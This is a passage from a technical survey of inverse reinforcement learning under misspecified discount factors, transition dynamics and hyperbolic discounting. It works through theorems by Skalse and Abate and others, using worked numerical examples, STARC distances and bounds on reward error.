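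regret ≤ U × (highest J₁ − lowest J₁) × d,

where U is a constant that depends on the environment but not on the rewards. They also proved a bound in the other direction. There is always some pair of policies for which the regret is at least L × (highest J₁ − lowest J₁) × d, for another positive constant L. A small distance is therefore both sufficient and necessary for a small worst-case regret.

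A policy's return is linear in how often the policy makes each transition, so each reward defines a direction in which the return rises. If the directions for two rewards differ by a small angle, moving along one can't lose much return under the other reward.

Suppose the commuter's true rewards are 2 for the bus, 1 for the bicycle and 0 for the taxi, but an assistant estimates them as 1, 2 and 0, a distance of 0.5. If the assistant picks the option it rates highest, it chooses the bicycle, and the commuter loses 1 out of a possible 2. In the worst case, the assistant replaces the bus with a coin toss between the bicycle and the taxi. Its estimated reward stays the same, because the average of 2 and 0 equals the 1 it assigns to the bus. The commuter's true return falls from 2 to 0.5, a loss of 1.5 out of a possible 2.

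Earlier measures did not have both bounds. The best known was EPIC, which Adam Gleave and colleagues proposed in 2020. It removes shaping but not redistribution, so two rewards that differ only by redistribution can be nearly the maximum distance apart. By that measure, even a learner with a perfect model would fail. Skalse and colleagues compared the measures on 49,152 pairs of rewards in random environments with 32 states and four actions. The correlation with regret was 0.78 for EPIC and 0.86 for a STARC distance that used a different method for the first step.

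Any other distance with both bounds must agree with STARC up to constant factors, so switching to another distance could avoid the results below only if that distance lacked one of the bounds. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that their definition of regret is strict and that a more permissive one might allow weaker guarantees.

### The two theorems

Skalse and Abate changed the definition of robustness from their 2023 paper by replacing "equivalent" with "at most ε apart". A model f is ε-robust to misspecification with g if every reward that fits g's behaviour under f is within ε of the true reward, and the same holds when the behaviour comes from f. As before, f must be able to produce every policy that g can, and f and g must differ.

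Their Theorem 4 concerns the discount factor. It has three conditions:

- Shaping a reward with the model's own γ never changes the policy that the model predicts.
- The learner assumes γ₁, and the demonstrator follows the same model with a different value, γ₂.
- In at least one state, the choice of action affects the probabilities of the next states.

The learner's model is then not ε-robust for any ε below 0.5, whichever discount factor γ₃ one uses to measure the distance, including γ₁ and γ₂.

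Theorem 5 is the corresponding result for transitions. It assumes that redistributing a reward under the model's own τ never changes the predicted policy, and that the learner's τ₁ differs from the demonstrator's τ₂ for at least one action in one state. Under these assumptions, the model is again not ε-robust for any ε below 0.5, regardless of the dynamics τ₃ and discount factor used to measure the distance.

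Both theorems assume that there are finitely many states and actions, that every state is reachable, and that the learner is given the demonstrator's exact policy. They allow the reward to be any function R(s,a,s′). The optimality, Boltzmann-rational and MCE models meet the conditions.

Both theorems apply to any error, however small. A learner that assumes a discount factor of 0.9000001 instead of 0.9 has no better guarantee than one that assumes 0.5. But a wrong β or α still does no harm, because it only rescales the reward.

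### Why the size of the mistake does not matter

The proof builds on the counterexamples from 2023. As in those examples, the discount factor used for judging, γ₃, differs from at least one of the learner's and the demonstrator's. Let γ be one that it differs from. Shaping with γ gives a reward R† that has no effect on behaviour at γ but makes some policies better than others at γ₃.

For any reward R, adding a large multiple of R† gives R₊, and subtracting it gives R₋. At discount factor γ, all three rewards lead to the same behaviour. At γ₃, the multiple of R† outweighs R, so R₊ and R₋ rank policies in almost opposite orders and are almost 1 apart. Either the learner may infer both rewards from the same behaviour, or it cannot distinguish between demonstrators who have them.

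In either case, a single reward can't be close to both R₊ and R₋. By the triangle inequality, its distances from the two add up to at least nearly 1, so it is about 0.5 or more from at least one of them.

Skalse and Abate set R to zero in the published proof. This makes R₊ and R₋ exactly 1 apart, but it also makes the demonstrator indifferent between all actions. Starting from a different R shows that the problem also arises with other demonstrators. Comparing angles gives a slightly stronger result than the triangle inequality. The angles from any standardised reward to two opposite ones add up to 180 degrees, so at least one is 90 degrees or more. The learner's answer is therefore about 0.71 or more from R₊ or R₋, unless it makes all policies equal.

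The proof for τ is the same, except that it uses redistribution instead of shaping. For an action whose outcomes differ between the two transition functions, R† averages 0 under one and 1 under the other.

A smaller mistake doesn't help. It reduces the effect of R†, but one can compensate by adding a larger multiple of R†, since the theorems don't limit how large rewards can be.

### A discount factor of 0.90 instead of 0.91

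Skalse and Abate illustrate Theorem 4 with three states. From s₀ the demonstrator can go directly to the end or go through s₁ first. Suppose the direct route gives a reward of 0.5, while the longer route gives 0 for the step to s₁ and 1 for the step from s₁ to the end. With a discount factor of 0.91, the longer route is worth 0.91. A Boltzmann-rational or MCE demonstrator with β or α equal to 1 takes it 60 per cent of the time.

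The learner assumes a discount factor of 0.90. To fit the behaviour, it needs rewards that make the longer route worth 0.91 at its own discount factor, with the direct route still at 0.5. Two of the many possibilities are:

| | s₀ to s₁ | s₁ to end | Longer route at γ = 0.90 | Longer route at γ = 0.91 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| true reward | 0 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| first fit | 0.01 | 1 | 0.91 | 0.92 |
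| second fit | 45.01 | −49 | 0.91 | 0.42 |

The second fit is the first with shaping from a potential of 50 on s₁. The learner adds 0.90 × 50 = 45 to the reward for the first step and subtracts 50 from the reward for the second. At a discount factor of 0.90, the subtraction is worth 45 from the start of the route, so the two changes cancel. At 0.91 it is worth 45.5, so the route's return is 0.5 lower than under the first fit.

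At the demonstrator's real discount factor, the direct route is better under the second fit. This environment has only one choice, so reversing the preference there reverses the whole policy ordering, and the second fit's distance from the true reward is 1. An assistant that optimised the second fit would always take the direct route and earn the demonstrator 0.5 instead of 0.91.

Now reduce the mistake to a tenth, so that the learner assumes 0.909. Rewards of 454.501 and −499 fit the same behaviour:

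454.501 − 0.909 × 499 = 0.91
454.501 − 0.91 × 499 = 0.411

The preference flips again, but the rewards have to be about ten times as large. This does not show whether a real learner would infer such rewards.

The same thing happens if one judges the reward at the learner's discount factor of 0.90 instead. A second demonstrator's longer route might give rewards of −45.5 and then 51. At 0.91 this route is also worth 0.91, so the second demonstrator behaves like the first. But at 0.90 it is worth only 0.4, so the direct route would be better. Every reward the learner can infer favours the longer route at 0.90, which is right for the first demonstrator but not for the second.

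### A one-point mistake about the dynamics

For transitions, suppose someone can go for a walk or stay at home. The walk ends at a lake 51 per cent of the time and on a hill 49 per cent of the time, and the person knows this. A walk is worth 1 wherever it ends, and staying at home is worth 0. With β = 1, the person goes for a walk 73 per cent of the time.

The learner believes that the two endings are equally likely. It needs rewards for the lake and the hill that average 1 under that belief:

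| | Lake | Hill | Walk, if the chance of the lake is 0.50 | Walk, if the chance is 0.51 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| true reward | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| another fit | −59 | 61 | 1 | −0.2 |
| another fit | 61 | −59 | 1 | 2.2 |

All three rewards explain the behaviour perfectly. But under the second, the walk is truly worth

0.51 × (−59) + 0.49 × 61 = −0.2,

so it would be better to stay at home. Again there is only one choice, so this reward is at a distance of 1 from the true one. If the gap between lake and hill rewards is 2D, the learner's one-point mistake changes the value of the walk by 0.02D. Any D above 50 can therefore outweigh the person's real preference.

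### Opposite directions on a slippery grid

In these examples, the rewards have to be far larger than the preferences they distort. Much smaller rewards are enough when the two transition functions differ more, as on the slippery grid from the 2023 results, which Skalse and Abate use again in 2024. An agent that leaves this grid on one side comes back on the other, so every square offers the same options.

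The two rewards in that example have a STARC distance of 0 on the slippery grid. On a grid without slipping, the simple reward (1 for any move to the right, −1 for any move to the left) favours going right and the other favours going left, so their distance is 1.

Here the two environments differ a great deal, which might seem to explain the reversal. But it also works with a small difference. Suppose the agent slips onto a diagonal 10 per cent of the time on one grid and 9 per cent on the other, and give −19 for moving straight right and 181 for each diagonal:

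slipping 10 per cent of the time: 0.90 × (−19) + 0.10 × 181 = 1
slipping 9 per cent of the time: 0.91 × (−19) + 0.09 × 181 = −1

With the signs reversed for moves to the left, this reward ranks policies in the same order as the simple reward on the first grid and in the opposite order on the second.

### Small changes to the observed policy

Theorem 3 covers a different kind of error: the demonstrator's policy differs slightly, for any reason, from the one the learner's model predicts. Skalse and Abate first show that a model is robust to all sufficiently small differences in policy exactly when rewards that are far apart always produce policies that are far apart. Theorem 3 then proves that no continuous model has this property. However small the difference in policy, there is no guarantee that the distance between the inferred and true rewards stays within any bound below 1.

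The proof uses weak preferences. With β = 1, a commuter takes the bus on 50.25 per cent of mornings if the bus is worth 0.01 more than the bicycle, and on 49.75 per cent if the bicycle is worth 0.01 more. The two policies are almost identical, but the distance between the rewards is 1. A learner would need to observe about 160,000 mornings to tell the policies apart with reasonable confidence, so sampling error alone can lead it to confuse them.

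The theorem still applies if rewards close to zero are ruled out, provided the set of possible rewards includes all those of some fixed size. A large reward can express a weak preference. For example, adding 100 to the rewards for both the bus and the bicycle makes the reward large without making the preference any stronger. A minimum size would help only if it applied to the reward after the first step of standardisation.

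This result is less worrying than the other two because a commuter with such a weak preference loses only 0.01 by taking the wrong transport. The distance is large only because STARC ignores scale. By contrast, the demonstrator with the discount factor of 0.91 had a clear preference and lost 0.41.

### What the lack of a guarantee implies

The theorems show that the learner has no guarantee against errors this large, but they don't show how likely such errors are. Under the definition used, a guarantee must cover every reward that fits the behaviour, so a single bad fit rules it out. In the discount example, a learner that inferred rewards of 0.01 and 1 would have ranked all policies correctly despite its mistake.

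For an MCE demonstrator, there is always at least one reward that fits the behaviour and orders policies correctly under the demonstrator's own τ and γ. One is the trivial reward from the first section, α log π(a|s). It contains neither τ nor γ, so it fits the behaviour whatever the learner assumes. Under the demonstrator's τ and γ, it differs from the true reward only by shaping and redistribution, so it gives the same policy ordering. In the discount example, it gives −0.51 for setting out towards s₁ and −0.92 for the direct route, which is the right order at γ = 0.91. As in the bus service example, though, this reward can't be used to predict what the demonstrator would do if the environment changed.

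No rule for choosing among the rewards that fit the behaviour is safe for every demonstrator if the chosen reward will be used under a different τ or γ. In their longer paper of November 2024, Skalse and Abate proved that this failure occurs for every true reward, not only for unusual demonstrators. The rewards that produce the same behaviour always include some that are almost 1 apart in the new environment, even if the learner's model of the demonstrator is exactly right. Knowing something about the true reward is therefore not enough unless the learner also restricts which rewards it can return.

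One natural restriction is to let rewards depend only on the state and the action, and not on the outcome. Skalse and Abate point out that no two such rewards differ by redistribution alone, so Theorem 5 no longer applies and a model may tolerate some error in τ. But they also note that shaping and redistribution can still act together. That is enough to bring the problem back. Suppose the person on the walk has a discount factor of 0.9, and the learner again thinks that the lake and the hill are equally likely. It could infer a reward of 55 for setting out and −120 for whatever the person does on reaching the lake:

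chance of the lake 0.50: 55 − 0.9 × 0.50 × 120 = 1
chance of the lake 0.51: 55 − 0.9 × 0.51 × 120 = −0.08

Neither reward depends on the outcome of the action that earns it, yet the walk has again become worse than staying at home.

Skalse and Abate also suggest requiring that the learned reward be close to the true one with high probability. Suppose that true rewards are usually simple and that the learner always prefers simple explanations. If no two simple rewards that are far apart produce the same behaviour, the learner will usually be right. They leave open which definition of simplicity, if any, would achieve this when τ or γ is wrong.

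## 2024 to 2026: demonstrators who do not discount exponentially

The theorems of 2023 and 2024 suppose that the demonstrator discounts exponentially, giving a reward t steps away the weight γᵗ, and that the learner at worst has the wrong γ. Many behavioural scientists think that people discount hyperbolically instead, with the weight

d(t) = 1/(1 + kt),

where a larger k means less patience. With k = 1, a reward loses half its weight over the first step of delay, a third of the remainder over the second and a quarter of what is then left over the third. Under exponential discounting it would lose the same fraction every time.

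### A gym membership

Skalse and Abate (2025), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, give the example of someone who can buy a gym membership or go home. Buying has a reward of −1. At the gym, the person can exercise, for −16, or go home after all, for 0. Exercise brings a benefit of 30 one step later. With k = 1, the plan to buy and exercise is worth

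−1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1,

which beats going home. Once the person has paid, exercising is worth

−16 + 30/2 = −1,

and going home is better. The person has learned nothing new in the meantime. Beforehand, the benefit carries two thirds of the weight of the effort, but at the gym it carries only half, and exercise is worthwhile only if that ratio is above 16/30. For an exponential discounter the ratio is γ at both moments, so the preference can't flip.

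Exponential discounting is the only kind that never produces such reversals, a result that goes back to Robert Strotz in 1955. Avoiding them requires the ratio between the weights of neighbouring steps to be the same at every delay, which makes the weights powers of a single γ.

### How people discount

In experiments, people reverse their preferences in ways that fit hyperbolic discounting. Skalse and Abate cite studies of this from 1981 to 2002. In the earliest, Richard Thaler asked people how much money they would want later in place of $15 now. The median answers were $20 after a month, $50 after a year and $100 after ten years. Under exponential discounting, these answers imply yearly discount factors of 0.03, 0.30 and 0.83. A hyperbola fits better but still not well, since its parameter k falls from 4 to 0.6 per year. The questions were hypothetical, and someone who doubts that the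 money will arrive would also ask for more.

Marco Percoco and Peter Nijkamp pooled widely varying estimates of discount rates in a 2009 meta-analysis. But a hyperbolic discounter has no single γ to estimate.

### Resolute, naïve and sophisticated

If preferences change with time, it is no longer clear what the best policy is. Skalse and Abate define three kinds of demonstrator:

- A resolute one makes the best plan as judged at the start and sticks to it. This person buys the membership and exercises.
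- A naïve one makes the best plan as judged now, takes its first step, and then plans afresh. This person buys the membership and goes home.
- A sophisticated one chooses the best action now, given what it will really do later. This person foresees going home from the gym and doesn't buy.

With exponential discounting, all three are the same as optimal behaviour. The definitions work for any discount function that gives immediate reward a weight of 1, including that of a planner who ignores rewards more than n steps away. Most of the results assume that every episode ends within a fixed number of steps, because hyperbolic weights sum to infinity, so returns could otherwise be infinite.

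A resolute person's choice can depend on when in the episode the offer comes. Suppose k = 1 and the person can take a reward of 2 now or 3 one step later. At the start of the episode, the discounted values are 2 and 1.5, so the person takes the 2. Two steps in, the person still discounts from the start, so the values are 2/3 and 3/4, and the person waits for the 3. A naïve or sophisticated person takes the 2 both times.

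To allow for mistakes, Skalse and Abate give each type its own Q-function and put it into the Boltzmann formula. For sophisticated behaviour, they also assume that the person chooses between tied actions with equal probability. This rule is needed because a person may be indifferent tomorrow between two actions but have a strong preference between them today, so today's values depend on how tomorrow's tie is broken.

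### What a correct model leaves open

Skalse and Abate prove that if the learner knows the dynamics, the discount function, the type of demonstrator and β, a naïve or sophisticated demonstrator's policy determines the reward up to a generalised form of potential shaping. Two rewards are indistinguishable exactly when, in each state s, their Q-values differ by the same amount Φ(s) for every action. Because this condition depends only on Q-values, it also covers S′-redistribution.

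Shaping has a simple formula under exponential discounting, but here one has to work out the compensating rewards backwards from the end of the episode. Suppose the naïve gym buyer's whole benefit of 30 is removed. Exercise loses 30/2 = 15 in value, so its reward has to rise from −16 to −1. Seen from home, the best continuation after buying was worth 2 (exercise and benefit) and is now worth 0 (going home), so the reward for buying has to rise from −1 to 1.

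| | Buy | Exercise | Benefit afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| original reward | −1 | −16 | 30 |
| altered reward | 1 | −1 | 0 |

With β = 1, a naïve person with either reward buys the membership 73 per cent of the time and then exercises 27 per cent of the time. Under the first reward, the person wants to get fit but keeps putting it off, while under the second they like having a membership and get nothing from exercise. These two people would want different things from an assistant that could hold them to their plans, but even a learner whose model is exactly right cannot distinguish them.

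The same thing happens with sophisticated people if the altered reward for buying stays at −1. Both then buy only 27 per cent of the time, even though one would gain from a contract that forced them to exercise and the other has no use for a gym.

The learner is worse off here than with exponential discounting, where a correct Boltzmann-rational model lets it recover the demonstrator's whole policy ordering. The two gym-goers even have different optimal policies under exponential discounting. At γ = 0.9, buying and exercising has a value of 8.9 under the original reward, but buying and going home is better under the altered one.

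A theorem in the paper's appendix suggests a reason to judge a hyperbolic discounter's life by an exponential standard. If one policy beats another with no discounting, an exponential discounter with γ close enough to 1 also prefers it, and so does a hyperbolic discounter when all of its consequences are far enough away. For example, ten steps ahead, the original gym plan is worth 0.88 to the person who will later refuse to exercise. A high γ therefore roughly matches what such people want for themselves well in advance, though they may not accept that view when the time comes to act.

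### The smallest example

The proof of Theorem 8, the paper's more general result, needs an environment with only one decision. The demonstrator can end the episode immediately and collect a reward, or enter a chain of states and collect a reward after t steps. Let d(t) be the weight the demonstrator gives to a reward t steps away. Adding x to the immediate reward and x/d(t) to the delayed one raises the value of both options by x, so behaviour stays the same. If the delay is given a different weight, the values of the two options change by different amounts.

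With k = 1 and a delay of two steps, the demonstrator's weight for the delayed reward is 1/3. Each cell in the last three columns compares the value of ending now with the value of waiting:

| Reward now | Reward in two steps | Demonstrator, k = 1 | γ = 0.5 | γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 1 and 2 | 1 and 1.5 | 1 and 4.86 |
| 7 | 24 | 7 and 8 | 7 and 6 | 7 and 19.44 |
| −3 | −6 | −3 and −2 | −3 and −1.5 | −3 and −4.86 |

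Waiting is better by 1 for all three demonstrators, so they behave identically, whether they are resolute, naïve or sophisticated. At γ = 0.9, the third would do better to take the unpleasant outcome sooner. At γ = 0.5, the second should take the 7. A γ of about 0.58 would rank the options correctly in all three cases, because its square is 1/3, but it would give the wrong weight to a one-step delay.

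By Theorem 8, if two discount functions differ at any delay that can occur, there is an environment in which every true reward has an alternative that produces the same behaviour under the first function but different behaviour under the second. The same holds for optimal policies under exponential discounting, unless the demonstrator's own discount function is exponential with the same γ. The only safe choice of γ for an exponential demonstrator is therefore its own, and no choice is safe in every environment for a hyperbolic one.

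Theorem 9 covers every episodic environment in which some action affects which non-terminal state comes next, provided that the two discount functions differ at a delay of one step. For a demonstrator with k = 1, this condition holds for every γ except 0.5. The proof adds x to the reward for entering a state and subtracts x/d(1) from the reward for leaving it.

Skalse and Abate state Theorem 9 for all three types, but it fails for some resolute demonstrators. The advance and the repayment cancel for someone who counts delays from the present, whereas a resolute person counts them from the start. Return to the offer of 2 now or 3 a step later, and suppose that the learner doesn't know these two rewards, U and V. It observes a resolute person facing the offer both at the start and two steps in. With β = 1, the log odds of taking U are

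at the start: U − V/2 = 0.5
two steps in: U/3 − V/4 = −0.083.

Only U = 2 and V = 3 satisfy both equations. If other rewards are also unknown, the equations still determine the differences between the two options at each delay. Those differences are enough to predict what a person with any other discount function would choose here. Watching a naïve person twice would only give the first equation again. The paper does not describe exactly which rewards are consistent with a resolute demonstrator's behaviour, because the backwards construction may have no solution when the resolute Q-function changes with time and the reward can't.

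### When the learner assumes exponential discounting

The results so far apply when the learner knows the demonstrator's discount function. In practice, the learner will usually assume exponential discounting, which is wrong for these demonstrators. Skalse and Abate leave the analysis of this mistake to further work.

In the gym example, suppose a learner using the ordinary Boltzmann-rational model watches the naïve buyer with the original reward, and assigns going home a value of 0. The person exercises only 27 per cent of the time once at the gym, so the learner infers that exercise and its benefit are together worth −1. An exponential discounter would have foreseen going home and expected nothing from the membership, but this person buys it 73 per cent of the time. The learner therefore infers that buying is itself worth 1, when its true value is −1. It makes this error whatever γ it assumes,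 so a better estimate of γ wouldn't help.

As Rawat and Rust point out, γ can't be identified from choices alone. Here the learner also can't tell from the choices that the discounting isn't exponential, because a model with exponential discounting fits them perfectly.

A worst-case result about this mistake also follows from Theorem 8 in one step, although the paper doesn't state it. The three demonstrators in the table behave identically, so a learner that assumes γ = 0.9 will infer, for each of them, some reward that makes waiting better at 0.9. For the third demonstrator, this is the reverse of the truth, and since there is only one choice, the whole policy ordering is reversed.

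The narrower question left open in 2024 was whether hyperbolic models are as sensitive to errors in their own parameter as exponential models are to errors in γ. Theorem 4 showed that exponential models lose their guarantee after any error in γ. The November 2024 preprint of Skalse and Abate's long article, which *Artificial Intelligence* published in 2026, does not answer the question. In it they prove their theorem about wrong discounting only for an exponential γ, and list hyperbolic discounting as a possible extension. Skalse's 2025 Oxford doctoral thesis still lists it as one.

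For short episodes, though, the answer is already implicit in Theorem 4. If no reward is more than one step away, a hyperbolic discounter with parameter k is the same as an exponential one with γ = 1/(1 + k), so the same arithmetic applies. Suppose that someone with k = 1 can have 2 now or 5 a step later. Waiting is better by 0.5. A learner that assumes k = 1.1 could explain the behaviour with rewards of −18 now and −36.75 later:

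learner's k of 1.1: −36.75/2.1 = −17.5, so waiting is better by 0.5
true k of 1: −36.75/2 = −18.375, so waiting is worse by 0.375

As with γ, a smaller error can have the same effect if the rewards are larger, so hyperbolic models are no safer in the worst case, at least in environments like this one.

A full counterpart to Theorem 4 would also have to cover longer episodes. STARC distances can't measure the error in those episodes under the demonstrator's own discounting, because they rank policies by exponentially discounted return. To define a hyperbolic version, one would first have to choose between the person's ranking of policies when buying the gym membership and their ranking once at the gym.

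## 2021 to 2026: why the results differ, and what keeps the error small

For demonstrators who discount exponentially, Hong and colleagues proved that the squared reward error is at most proportional to the mistake about the dynamics or the discount factor, while Skalse and Abate proved that an arbitrarily small mistake removes any useful guarantee. These results are compatible because they apply to different problems. A formula that neither paper gives, but that follows from the MCE inversion formula in a few lines, explains the difference.

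### The mistake times the inferred values

Suppose that the demonstrator follows the MCE model and knows the true dynamics, and that someone will use the inferred reward in the same environment. The learner assumes different dynamics or a different discount factor. Let R be the reward it infers and V the soft value it computes from R. Since its model reproduces the observed policy π,

α log π(a|s) = E_assumed[R + γ_assumed V(s′)] − V(s).

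In the true environment, the expected reward for an action is E_true[R]. Adding and subtracting γ_true E_true[V(s′)] and using the equation above gives

E_true[R] = {α log π(a|s) + V(s) − γ_true E_true[V(s′)]} + residual,

residual = E_true[R + γ_true V(s′)] − E_assumed[R + γ_assumed V(s′)].

The part in braces is Cao and colleagues' formula with the true dynamics and the true discount factor, so it is a reward that ranks all policies correctly. Any error in the ranking comes from the residual. If only the dynamics are wrong, the residual is

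(E_true − E_assumed)[R + γV(s′)],

and if only the discount factor is wrong, it is

(γ_true − γ_assumed) E[V(s′)].

Either way, the residual is the learner's mistake multiplied by rewards and values that the learner itself inferred. It accounts for the shifts in the earlier examples:

| Example | Mistake | What the learner inferred | Residual | Value before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| longer route, γ of 0.90 instead of 0.91 | 0.01 | V(s₁) = −49 | −0.49 | 0.91, 0.42 |
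| longer route, γ of 0.909 instead of 0.91 | 0.001 | V(s₁) = −499 | −0.499 | 0.91, 0.411 |
| walk, chance of the lake 0.50 instead of 0.51 | 0.01 | −59 at the lake, 61 on the hill | −1.2 | 1, −0.2 |
| bus punctual 90 per cent of the time instead of 80 | 0.1 | early arrival worth 10 more, discounted to 9 | −0.9 | 6.2, 5.3 |

The formula also explains why the trivial reward, α log π(a|s), ranks policies correctly whatever the learner assumes. This reward doesn't depend on the next state and its V is zero everywhere, so the residual is zero.

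But V measures how much better it is to be in one state than another, and one needs that to predict what the demonstrator would do if the dynamics changed. Cao and colleagues give such predictions as a main reason for inferring a reward, citing Robert Lucas's 1976 warning to economists that people's decision rules change when government policy does. The information that makes a reward useful in other environments therefore also exposes it to the learner's mistakes.

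*Symmetry-Guided Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives a bound of nearly the same form for several demonstrators acting together. For every reward that fits the true problem, some reward that fits the estimated problem differs from it by at most γ Σ |V(s′)(P − P̂)|, plus a term for actions that the estimated policy takes but the demonstrators never take. Here P and P̂ are the true and estimated transition probabilities. The bound shows that such a reward exists, but it doesn't guarantee that the learner will choose it.

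### A guarantee for bounded rewards

Suppose the learner considers only rewards between −Rmax and Rmax. Let m be the size of its mistake: the difference between the two discount factors or, for dynamics, the mismatch d that Viano and colleagues used. If someone switches to a policy that the inferred reward ranks at least as high as the old one, the demonstrator's true loss is at most

m × (2Rmax + α log|A|) / ((1 − γ_assumed)(1 − γ_true)).

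This follows from the residual formula:

1. The reward in braces gives every policy the same return as the demonstrator's true reward, apart from a constant that depends only on the starting state.
2. The inferred reward can therefore favour a worse policy only if the residuals outweigh the true difference in return.
3. The soft values of two states differ by at most (2Rmax + α log|A|)/(1 − γ_assumed), where α log|A| is the most that the entropy term can add at each step. The residuals can vary by at most m times this, and adding them up over all steps gives the factor of 1/(1 − γ_true).

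This bound has the same denominators as Hong and colleagues' two corollaries, but it doesn't require a unique reward or log-concavity. Skalse and Abate's Theorems 4 and 5 have no Rmax, so the bound is infinite in their setting and doesn't contradict them.

This bound, like the earlier ones, is loose. With γ = 0.9, α = 1, two actions and rewards of up to 10, an error of one percentage point in the probability of one outcome gives a bound of 41, while the largest possible loss is 200. With γ = 0.99, the bound is 4,139, which is uninformative because the largest possible loss is 2,000.

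The limit on rewards must also be high enough to allow a reward that fits the demonstrations. If the learner happened to use the demonstrator's own V, it would infer the true reward plus a shift proportional to its mistake, such as −1.9 instead of −1 for the bus. A limit slightly above the size of the true reward is therefore enough.

### Skalse and Abate's objections to the positive results

| | Positive results | Negative results |
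|---|---|---|
| Rewards the learner may infer | a list of parameters that the data determine uniquely | any function R(s,a,s′) |
| Size of rewards | at most Rmax | unlimited |
| What the guarantee must cover | the average over datasets, for one true reward | every reward that fits and every demonstrator |
| Distance between rewards | squared difference in parameters | STARC distance, which ignores scale |

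Hong and colleagues assumed a unique reward because they saw uniqueness as a separate issue from the learner's wrong model. Skalse and Abate object that most real problems have no unique reward. The residual formula shows that the two issues are connected, so the objection is right on this point. If the data determine the reward, they also determine V, and the learner's mistake can only multiply that one V. Otherwise, V can be arbitrarily large.

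Skalse and Abate also call strong log-concavity an opaque condition that Hong and colleagues left mostly unexamined. The condition implies a unique reward. If two lists of parameters predicted the same policy, strong log-concavity would make every action more probable at the midpoint between them than at either end. But the probabilities always add up to 1, so they can't all be higher at the midpoint. Two rewards that differ by potential shaping predict the same policy, so strong log-concavity must fail when every reward function is allowed. Hong and colleagues' positive theorem and Skalse and Abate's Theorems 4 and 5 therefore never apply to the same problem.

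Hong and colleagues state the condition more strictly than necessary. It requires curvature in every state, and a state with only one action has none, but their proof uses only the average curvature over the observed actions.

The objection to straight-line distance is weaker. If two rewards never differ by more than δ on any step, optimizing the wrong one loses at most 2δ/(1 − γ) in expected discounted return, whatever the dynamics. Skalse and Abate point out that rewards a small distance apart can rank policies in opposite orders, but this happens only when the policies' returns differ little. Rewards that rank policies identically can also be far apart, but the bound still holds because it only limits how large the loss can be. An engineer who worries about losses can therefore reasonably measure distance in the reward's own units. Someone who wants to know which of two things a person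 prefers needs a measure like STARC, because getting the preference backwards is an error however weak the preference is.

Hong and colleagues compared parameters because they didn't know where people would use the reward. They argued that some environments would amplify small disagreements so much that no bound on performance was possible. The 2δ/(1 − γ) limit does bound the amplification if γ is known, though the factor can still be as large as 200 at γ = 0.99. Hong and colleagues also admitted that a small change in parameters might cause a large change in the reward itself.

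The remaining difference is between average and worst cases. Hong and colleagues mention a similar split in Bayesian statistics. Houman Owhadi and colleagues showed in 2015 that two similar models can lead to opposite conclusions, while Björn Sprungk showed in 2020 that inference is stable under a different measure of the distance between models.

### Limiting the size of rewards

In the example with three states, the demonstrator preferred the longer route by 0.41. A learner that assumes a discount factor of 0.90 instead of 0.91 can reverse this preference only if 0.01 × V(s₁) is below −0.41, that is, if V(s₁) is below −41. If the learner considers only rewards between −40 and 40, it will rank the routes correctly. If the error in the discount factor were ten times as large, the learner would have to consider only rewards between about −4 and 4.

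*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) limits rewards especially tightly, requiring them to be non-negative and add up to 1 over all state–action pairs. It also replaces the usual behavioural models with the weaker assumption that each of several demonstrators falls short of the best possible return by at most a stated amount. The learner keeps every reward that is consistent with all these bounds. Kim and colleagues prove that if some mixture of the demonstrators behaves almost optimally and their stated shortfalls are small, then optimal behaviour is also nearly optimal under every reward the learner keeps. They also construct cases where this guarantee can be made arbitrarily tight, but a maximum-entropy method and a method based on ranking the demonstrators still make errors above a fixed size.

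A demonstrator with slightly wrong beliefs loses only a little return when rewards are bounded, so a stated shortfall could account for such mistakes. But someone has to supply the shortfalls, and the learner needs the true dynamics to calculate the best possible return. A limit on size also doesn't rule out trivial answers, such as a constant reward, and Kim and colleagues need additional steps to avoid them.

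Instead of a fixed limit, the learner can choose the reward with the smallest sum of squares among those that fit. (The first step of the STARC distance picks the same reward, if one computes it with the learner's τ and γ.) In the three-state example, this reward is 0.146 for the step to s₁, 0.131 for the step from there to the end, and −0.146 for the direct route:

at γ = 0.90: 0.146 + 0.90 × 0.131 + 0.146 = 0.410
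at γ = 0.91: 0.146 + 0.91 × 0.131 + 0.146 = 0.411

The mistake has almost no effect. The same rule also keeps the ranking correct when the learner assumes that the bus is punctual 90 per cent of the time instead of 80. The smallest reward that fits makes the bus better than the bicycle by 0.19 in the real environment, close to the true 0.20. But it does this by assigning −0.01 to an early arrival and 0.01 to a late one, whereas the real commuter values an early arrival at 10. A learner that uses this reward gets today's ranking right, but wrongly predicts that if the bus became perfectly punctual, the commuter would still take it on about 55 per cent of mornings, when the real figure would be 88 per cent.

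### Where size limits fail

With a fixed limit, the learner is guaranteed to preserve only preferences stronger than the remaining error the limit allows. For example, if rewards can be as large as 40 and the assumed discount factor γ is off by 0.01, the learner can still reverse a preference of 0.1.

Choosing the smallest reward helps with many weak preferences too, but not with all of them. In the MCE model, V includes a bonus for having options, and this doesn't shrink with the reward. Suppose a traveller can go home or walk to a square with ten equally good cafés. With α = 1, the choice of cafés alone is worth log 10, or 2.30. Let going home have a reward of 0.01 and everything else 0, and let γ be 0.91. The log odds of walking to the square are

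0.91 × 2.303 − 0.01 = 2.085.

A learner that assumes a discount factor of 0.90 attributes 0.90 × 2.303 = 2.072 of this to the choice of cafés and the remaining 0.013 to a preference for the square. The traveller actually prefers going home by 0.01. The inferred reward therefore ranks policies in the reverse of their true order, which makes the STARC distance 1, but the traveller loses only 0.01 by acting on it.

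In Skalse and Abate's general result, how much error a model tolerates also depends on the strength of preferences. The Boltzmann-rational or MCE model keeps the STARC distance within a small ε only if the demonstrator behaves as the model predicts for some reward close to the true one. Apart from shaping, redistribution and scaling, the two rewards can differ by at most about 2ε times the true reward's size after the first step of standardisation, so the model tolerates a smaller difference when preferences are weaker. (Skalse and Abate give ε instead of 2ε because their calculation leaves out the halving in the definition of the distance.)

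### Rewards that depend on less

If rewards depend only on the state and the action, R cancels out of the residual for wrong dynamics because its expected value is the same under both transition functions. The residual is then γ(E_true − E_assumed)[V(s′)], and Cao and colleagues proved that V can be any function. In the earlier example with such rewards, the learner inferred a value of −120 for reaching the lake, so the residual was 0.01 × 0.9 × (−120) = −1.08.

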